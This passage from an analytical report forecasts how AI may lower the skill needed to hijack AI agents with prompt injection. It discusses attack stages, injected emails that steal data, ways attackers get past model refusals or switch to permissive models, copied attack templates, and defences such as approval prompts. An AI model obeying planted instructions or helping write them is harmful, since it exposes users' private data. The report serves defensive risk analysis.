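| Writing the text | Written injections and revised them using feedback | Getting no feedback from a stranger's agent |
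| Getting the agent to read it | Set up websites and sent phishing emails | Private document stores |
| Turning the hijack into gain | Extracted and sorted stolen data | Finding a buyer or collecting a payment |
| Avoiding detection | Rebuilt malware after security products flagged it | Records of what the hijacked agent did |

Anthropic observes that it is still mostly people who choose the targets, review the results and make money from them. Anna's rival would need little help with any of these tasks.

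Model safeguards block some of this help. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models automatically block requests for things like ransomware and mass data theft. Security professionals can apply for access to some riskier functions that both attackers and defenders need. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its 2026 report covers, though it could have missed some.

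Refusals seem to hinder novices more than experts. In the university contest, 91 per cent of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience, one of whom had asked outright for a target's social security number. In RAND's trial, half of the participants who had AI were refused at some point, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up messages to get past the refusal or move on.

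An attacker can also switch to a more permissive model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues chose their model partly because its safeguards rarely interrupted authorised testing. Criminals who use stolen keys can hide behind legitimate customers' accounts. Requests for help with prompt injection may be harder to recognise than requests for malware, because the injected text can look like an ordinary business email.

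AI could help attackers less with attacking agents than with conventional hacking, or it could help them more. In Hack The Box's contest, teams using AI had one of their largest advantages, four- to fivefold, in a group of subjects that included AI. But the company doesn't say how many of those challenges involved hijacking an agent, and the teams themselves chose whether to use AI.

AI can help beginners less with simple prompt injections, since many can already write them in plain English. It could help more against a well-defended agent, but it may be less reliable there than in conventional hacking. A program with a known flaw usually fails in the same way each time, and an attacker's AI can see what happened and correct its mistakes. But an agent may follow planted text once and ignore it the next time, and the attacker often doesn't find out which happened.

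Results from conventional hacking should apply better to the parts of an attack other than the injection. In the attack on Cline, stealing the credentials was the hard step, and writing the injection was easier. An agent that can solve RAND's challenges with almost no guidance might get a beginner through the credential theft, even if it doesn't help write the injection.

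## From skill floor to forecasts of attacker numbers

If AI helps more beginners complete an attack like the one on Cline, more people will be able to attack agents. Forecasting misuse also requires estimating how many of those people want to attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

### From ability to harm

A forecaster can sort potential attackers into groups with similar skills and estimate four numbers for each group:

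successful attacks per year = people willing × share able × attempts each × success per attempt

The yearly harm is each group's successes multiplied by the average damage per success, added up across the groups. The skill floor mainly affects the "share able", the fraction of willing people with enough expertise to carry out the attack.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 specialists are willing and able to attack agents. Each makes 500 attempts a year and succeeds 3 per cent of the time, which gives 15,000 successes. Another 100,000 people are willing, but only 1 per cent of them are able. Those 1,000 people make 5 attempts each and succeed 1 per cent of the time, which adds 50 successes.

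Suppose the skill floor falls, so that 20 per cent of the less skilled group are able to attack. Separately, suppose new tools let each of them make 500 attempts instead of 5. The table shows the effect of each change. The last column is based on $10,000 of damage for each success by a specialist and $100 for each success by anyone else.

| Change | Attackers | Successes per year | Harm ($ million) |
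|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 15,050 | 150.0 |
| Lower floor | 21,000 | 16,000 | 150.1 |
| More attempts | 2,000 | 20,000 | 150.5 |
| Both | 21,000 | 115,000 | 160.0 |

The number of attackers alone is a poor guide to harm. The lower floor increases the number of attackers more than tenfold but the number of successes by only 6 per cent. When the tools arrive as well, successes rise to 7.6 times their original level, while harm rises by 7 per cent. Harm would rise by the same factor as successes if every success did the same damage.

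In this example, more attempts make a bigger difference than a lower skill floor, partly because attempts rise 100-fold while the share of attackers able to succeed rises only 20-fold. More generally, that share can't exceed 100 per cent, so once it reaches 20 per cent it can only rise another fivefold, whereas attempts have no such limit. The two changes also multiply each other's effects. The lower floor alone adds 950 successes and the extra attempts alone add 4,950, but together they add almost 100,000.

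Specialists would probably use the new tools too. If their attempts rose tenfold, to 5,000 each, together they would succeed 150,000 times a year, more often than all the less skilled attackers.

The four numbers affect each other. Someone who wouldn't work for a month on an attack might try one that takes five minutes, so a lower skill floor could make more people willing to attack. The people it newly enables may be less skilled than those who could already attack, which would lower the average success rate. And when thousands of people attack the same agents, the companies that run those agents are more likely to notice.

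Contests help estimate only one of these numbers, the success rate per attempt. The 3 per cent in the example is close to the average in Gray Swan's contests, where players didn't have to find an agent or get it to read their text. Most criminals would do worse. No study has measured how many people are willing to attack an agent, or what share of them are able to.

### Three accounts of who will attack

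Much of the disagreement about future attacks comes down to which of these numbers is holding them back.

One view is that lack of skill has kept most potential attackers out, so a lower skill floor will lead to many more attackers. The best argument for this is that people with little skill already turn up in large numbers when something looks easy, as shown by the buyers of the criminal chatbot WormGPT and the many weak, AI-written bug bounty reports. If this view is right about agents, we should see many first-time attackers making many clumsy attempts.

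Clumsy attempts are common, as the résumés with hidden instructions show. But serious attempts are rare on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found very few injections meant to steal data. A count of first-time attackers would be the most direct test, but nobody has published one.

Another account is that a few people discover attacks and many others copy them. A good attack template raises the success rate of everyone who uses it, even if their skills stay the same. If this is how attacks spread, a few templates should account for most attacks. Use of a template should jump when it becomes public and collapse when developers block it.

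Attacks do cluster in this way. A few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and both the Cline attacker and players of Tensor Trust copied other people's texts. But most of the successful texts in Gray Swan's 2026 contest didn't belong to any universal template. Whether use jumps after publication is unknown, because finding out would require dated records of attacks on real agents.

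If copying drives attacks, past averages are a poor basis for forecasts. A year with few attacks may only mean that nobody released a template that was both effective and profitable.

A third possibility is that motive, delivery and payoff limit attacks, however little skill they take, as the scarcity of known victims suggests. If so, criminals will start attacking agents when they can easily get text in front of one and make money from what it does.

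Figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fit this account. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an attack on public-facing software, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote access service. None of these is specific to AI agents, though an investigator might classify an email that hijacked an assistant as phishing.

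The job applicants fit too, since they could easily deliver the text and benefit from it. But they are equally good evidence that many people will attack, because so many untrained applicants tried.

The weakness of the payoff account is that other factors could also explain why few victims are known. Some thefts may go undetected, and the rest of an attack still takes skill.

Companies that run agents could use their own logs to test the three accounts against each other. If a company lets an existing agent make payments without changing the model, the payoff account predicts more attacks and the crowd account doesn't. If someone releases an easy attack tool while agents' powers stay the same, the predictions reverse. If a developer blocks a popular template, successful attacks should fall sharply if most attackers are copying, and only slightly if most write their own.

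The payoff account explains current attacker numbers better than it predicts future ones. If payoffs rise, the number of new attackers will depend on how many people are able to attack and how easily others can copy them.

### What the UK's cyber agency has predicted

NCSC has published several dated forecasts of how AI will affect hacking, so it is possible to compare some of them with later events.

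NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked ahead about two years and rated how much AI would help attackers at three levels of skill. NCSC expected the least skilled to gain most in phishing and other ways of deceiving people, though "from low base", moderately in making malware and other tools, and not at all in lateral movement (getting from one computer to others on the same network). The assessment explicitly excluded threats to AI tools, so it doesn't cover attacks against agents.

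NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, briefly covered attacks on AI systems. It listed direct and indirect prompt injection among the techniques that attackers could already use to get through an AI system and into the systems connected to it. NCSC didn't estimate how many people would use these techniques or how much skill they would need. For hacking in general, it expected skilled criminals to package AI tools and sell them as a service, which would help novices gather information and cause disruption.

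Neither forecast gives a number of attackers. Most of the predictions are also too broad to be easily proven wrong. In 2024, NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but any increase would make that true, and it is hard to tell how much of an increase is due to AI.

The more specific predictions have had mixed results. The rating of no help with lateral movement is consistent with RAND's trial, in which almost nobody completed the harder chains of challenges even with AI. But the trial didn't isolate lateral movement.

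In 2025, NCSC also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Within about a year, Claude Code had solved all of RAND's challenges with almost no guidance. This suggests that skilled people may not be needed for much longer, but it doesn't refute NCSC's prediction, because nobody was defending those targets and a real advanced attack would be harder.

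Novices got tools, as NCSC had expected, but not only from criminals selling a service. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC warned on 24 November 2026 about software that lets AI agents break into systems. Developers originally built it for red teaming. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

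NCSC said that these tools exploit no new weaknesses and give the typical attacker no new capability. They work faster and search more thoroughly than people without them, and they cost little to run at scale. This looks much more like a rise in attempts per attacker than a fall in the skill floor. But the typical attacker isn't a beginner, and NCSC didn't report how many of the tools' users were new to hacking. The attacks also used AI agents against ordinary computer systems rather than targeting agents.

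NCSC's latest forecast is hard to judge because the rise in attacks that the agency later reported had already begun when it made the forecast. On 3 November, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At that point, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks after the warning, NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. That rise may still be much smaller than the surge in flaws.

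Constantin reports that NCSC considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that NCSC expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. NCSC therefore seems to expect attempts and success rates to change more than motives, but more people with the same motives could still start attacking if attacks become cheaper.

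NCSC's statistics are unlikely to show a wave of small attacks on agents. Its incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. If florists across the country lost their customer lists, most would never contact NCSC, and many wouldn't know about the loss.

### What the quantitative models estimate

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to put numbers on each part of the formula. They estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Their nine scenarios range from amateurs running phishing scams to leading nation-states stealing secrets, but none is an attack on an AI agent.

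For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm without AI, then how each number in that estimate would change as AI improved on two sets of hacking tests. They gave each estimate as a range of possible values and sampled from these ranges many times to get a distribution for total harm.

Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They answered separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Because this took a lot of the experts' time, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

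In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm. This result is less informative because the researchers had chosen only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. AI didn't consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse, and no single part of the formula accounted for most of the increase.

This is weak evidence against forecasts that concentrate on novices, because at least eight of the scenarios relied on the simulated experts. Where the researchers could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times as large as the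 simulated experts' estimates.

The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. One expert apparently ignored the starting figure and gave a value a third as large. So the estimates are least reliable for the number of attackers and their attempts, the two factors that dominated the invented example.

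The model also can't represent a change in the skill floor well, because its single figure for the number of attackers combines willingness and ability. If experts predict that AI will double that figure, their estimate alone doesn't show whether they expect more people to become able to attack or more able people to become willing. The researchers also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That was a sensible way to shorten the list, but a lower skill floor would matter most in those cases.

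Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative and warn against treating them as a forecast. The results are mainly useful for showing experts exactly which number they disagree about.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to propose shared risk levels at which AI companies would have to add safeguards. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. Their evidence of AI's hacking ability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and they describe their inputs as illustrative values they chose themselves.

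This model has no separate variable for the number of attackers. A thousand people making 500 attempts each and 100,000 people making 5 attempts each both count as 500,000 attacks. That is reasonable for estimating harm if both groups succeed equally often and do equal damage. But the difference matters when deciding how to respond, because a company can ban 1,000 persistent accounts much more easily than 100,000 occasional ones.

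Anterola and colleagues also keep the damage per successful attack fixed in their main calculation, while AI raises the number of attacks and, for some types of attack, the success rate. Keeping the damage fixed would overstate the harm if many of the additional attacks were by novices who stole small amounts, and understate it if AI helped attackers reach richer victims.

Even the starting estimate of global cybercrime damage is very uncertain. It is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, from 859,532 complaints. A 7 per cent rise in harm, like the one in the invented example, would be undetectable in a total this uncertain. Forecasters would have a better chance of detecting it in narrower data, such as payments that agents made to fraudsters.

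Both models treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and multiply the chances of passing each one. An attack on an agent involves six tasks, so making the writing task easy may not add many successes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of completing each task. The chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If writing becomes certain to succeed, the overall chance only doubles, to 3.1 per cent. If AI instead raises the chance on every task to 70 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.7⁶, or about 11.8 per cent.

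Some attackers can skip a task. For example, a florist who doesn't mind Anna finding out doesn't need to avoid detection. But in general, modest help with the whole attack can matter more than perfect help with writing the text. A forecaster who uses only studies of writing will miss most of the effect of that broader help.

### More agents to attack

Successful attacks could multiply even if the number of attackers stays the same, because there are more agents to attack. The formula has no separate term for the number of targets, but that number affects the success rate, since an email can hijack an assistant only if the recipient has one.

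Suppose the rival florist gives up on Anna and sends his email to 10,000 florists. If 1 per cent of them have an assistant that can read and send mail, and the text works on 3 per cent of those assistants, he gets three customer lists. If 30 per cent of florists have such an assistant, the same email gets him 90 lists, though he is no more skilled than before.

A larger return could also make more people willing to try. Growth in the number of agents can therefore raise two parts of the formula at once, so under the payoff account, attacks could increase suddenly even if the skill floor doesn't change.

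Better defences have the opposite effect. If the text worked on only 0.1 per cent of assistants, the rival would be back to three lists even if 30 per cent of florists used an assistant. An attack like this yields more over time only if agents spread faster than they become harder to hijack. In OpenAI's own tests, the failure rate against indirect injection fell by about a quarter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. If the same were true of real attacks, an increase of about a third in the number of agents would cancel the improvement.

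The growth in HackerOne's AI programmes shows that businesses are adopting more AI, although some of those systems may be chatbots that can't act. Agents for the general public, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, could add far more targets. Those targets would also be easier to reach, because an attacker who writes to strangers at random needs a large share of them to have an agent.

Counting account holders would still overstate the number of useful targets. Some users will never connect their email or a payment method, and others will require the agent to ask before it sends or buys anything. Companies could help forecasters by publishing how many users let an agent read outside text, reach private data and send messages without approval, the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

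If most people use one of a few products, an attacker can practise on his own agent and then use what works against millions of others. But the company behind a popular product can also protect all of its users with one update.

NCSC expects this protection to be uneven. In its 2025 assessment, it said a divide was almost certain between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. A forecast based on the newest agents would miss the older ones, which a beginner has the best chance of attacking successfully.

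### How defenders' responses change the result

So far, defenders in the invented example have done nothing. Suppose that of the 100,000 successes by less skilled attackers, 90,000 come from copies of shared templates. If developers block every template permanently and nobody finds another, total successes fall from 115,000 to 25,000.

More realistically, new templates keep appearing. Suppose one appears every ten weeks and works until developers block it. If blocking takes one week, copied attacks work a tenth of the time and succeed 9,000 times a year, bringing total successes to 34,000. If it takes five weeks, they succeed 45,000 times and the total is 70,000. This assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year. If they hurry to use each template while it works, quick blocking will help less.

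Skill also matters more when templates are blocked quickly, because specialists can write their own while people who can only copy have to wait for the next one. In the one-week case, specialists account for 44 per cent of all successes, compared with 13 per cent when templates never stop working.

Copied attacks may also be the easiest to block, because a text used by thousands of people is likely to reach the developer soon. A specialist can keep a good attack private and use it sparingly. In Tensor Trust, texts that had beaten a player's defence worked less than half as often after the player changed it.

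Blocking one attack doesn't remove the underlying weakness, as the series of similar flaws in Amazon's Kiro editor shows. Developers do better if they can block a trick that many attacks share, as He and colleagues partly did by retraining agents on a varied collection of attacks.

Limits on attempts can be as effective as blocking templates. In the example, cutting each less skilled attacker from 500 attempts a year to 50 would reduce the group's successes from 100,000 to 10,000. Such limits should work best against automated attacks, which NCSC says are currently noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. An attacker who practises on their own copy of an open model would also avoid most of the limits.

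Martin reports that the NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems, can monitor them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. But Martin also reports that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right if defenders need several years to make use of their advantage.

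Some defences work even if an attacker hijacks the agent. The company that sells Anna's assistant could make it ask her before sending anything to a new address. The rival's text might still hijack the assistant, but he wouldn't get the customer list unless Anna approved the email. Similarly, spending limits on payments reduce the damage from each successful attack. They might also make attacks less attractive, so fewer people would try, even if anyone could write the text.
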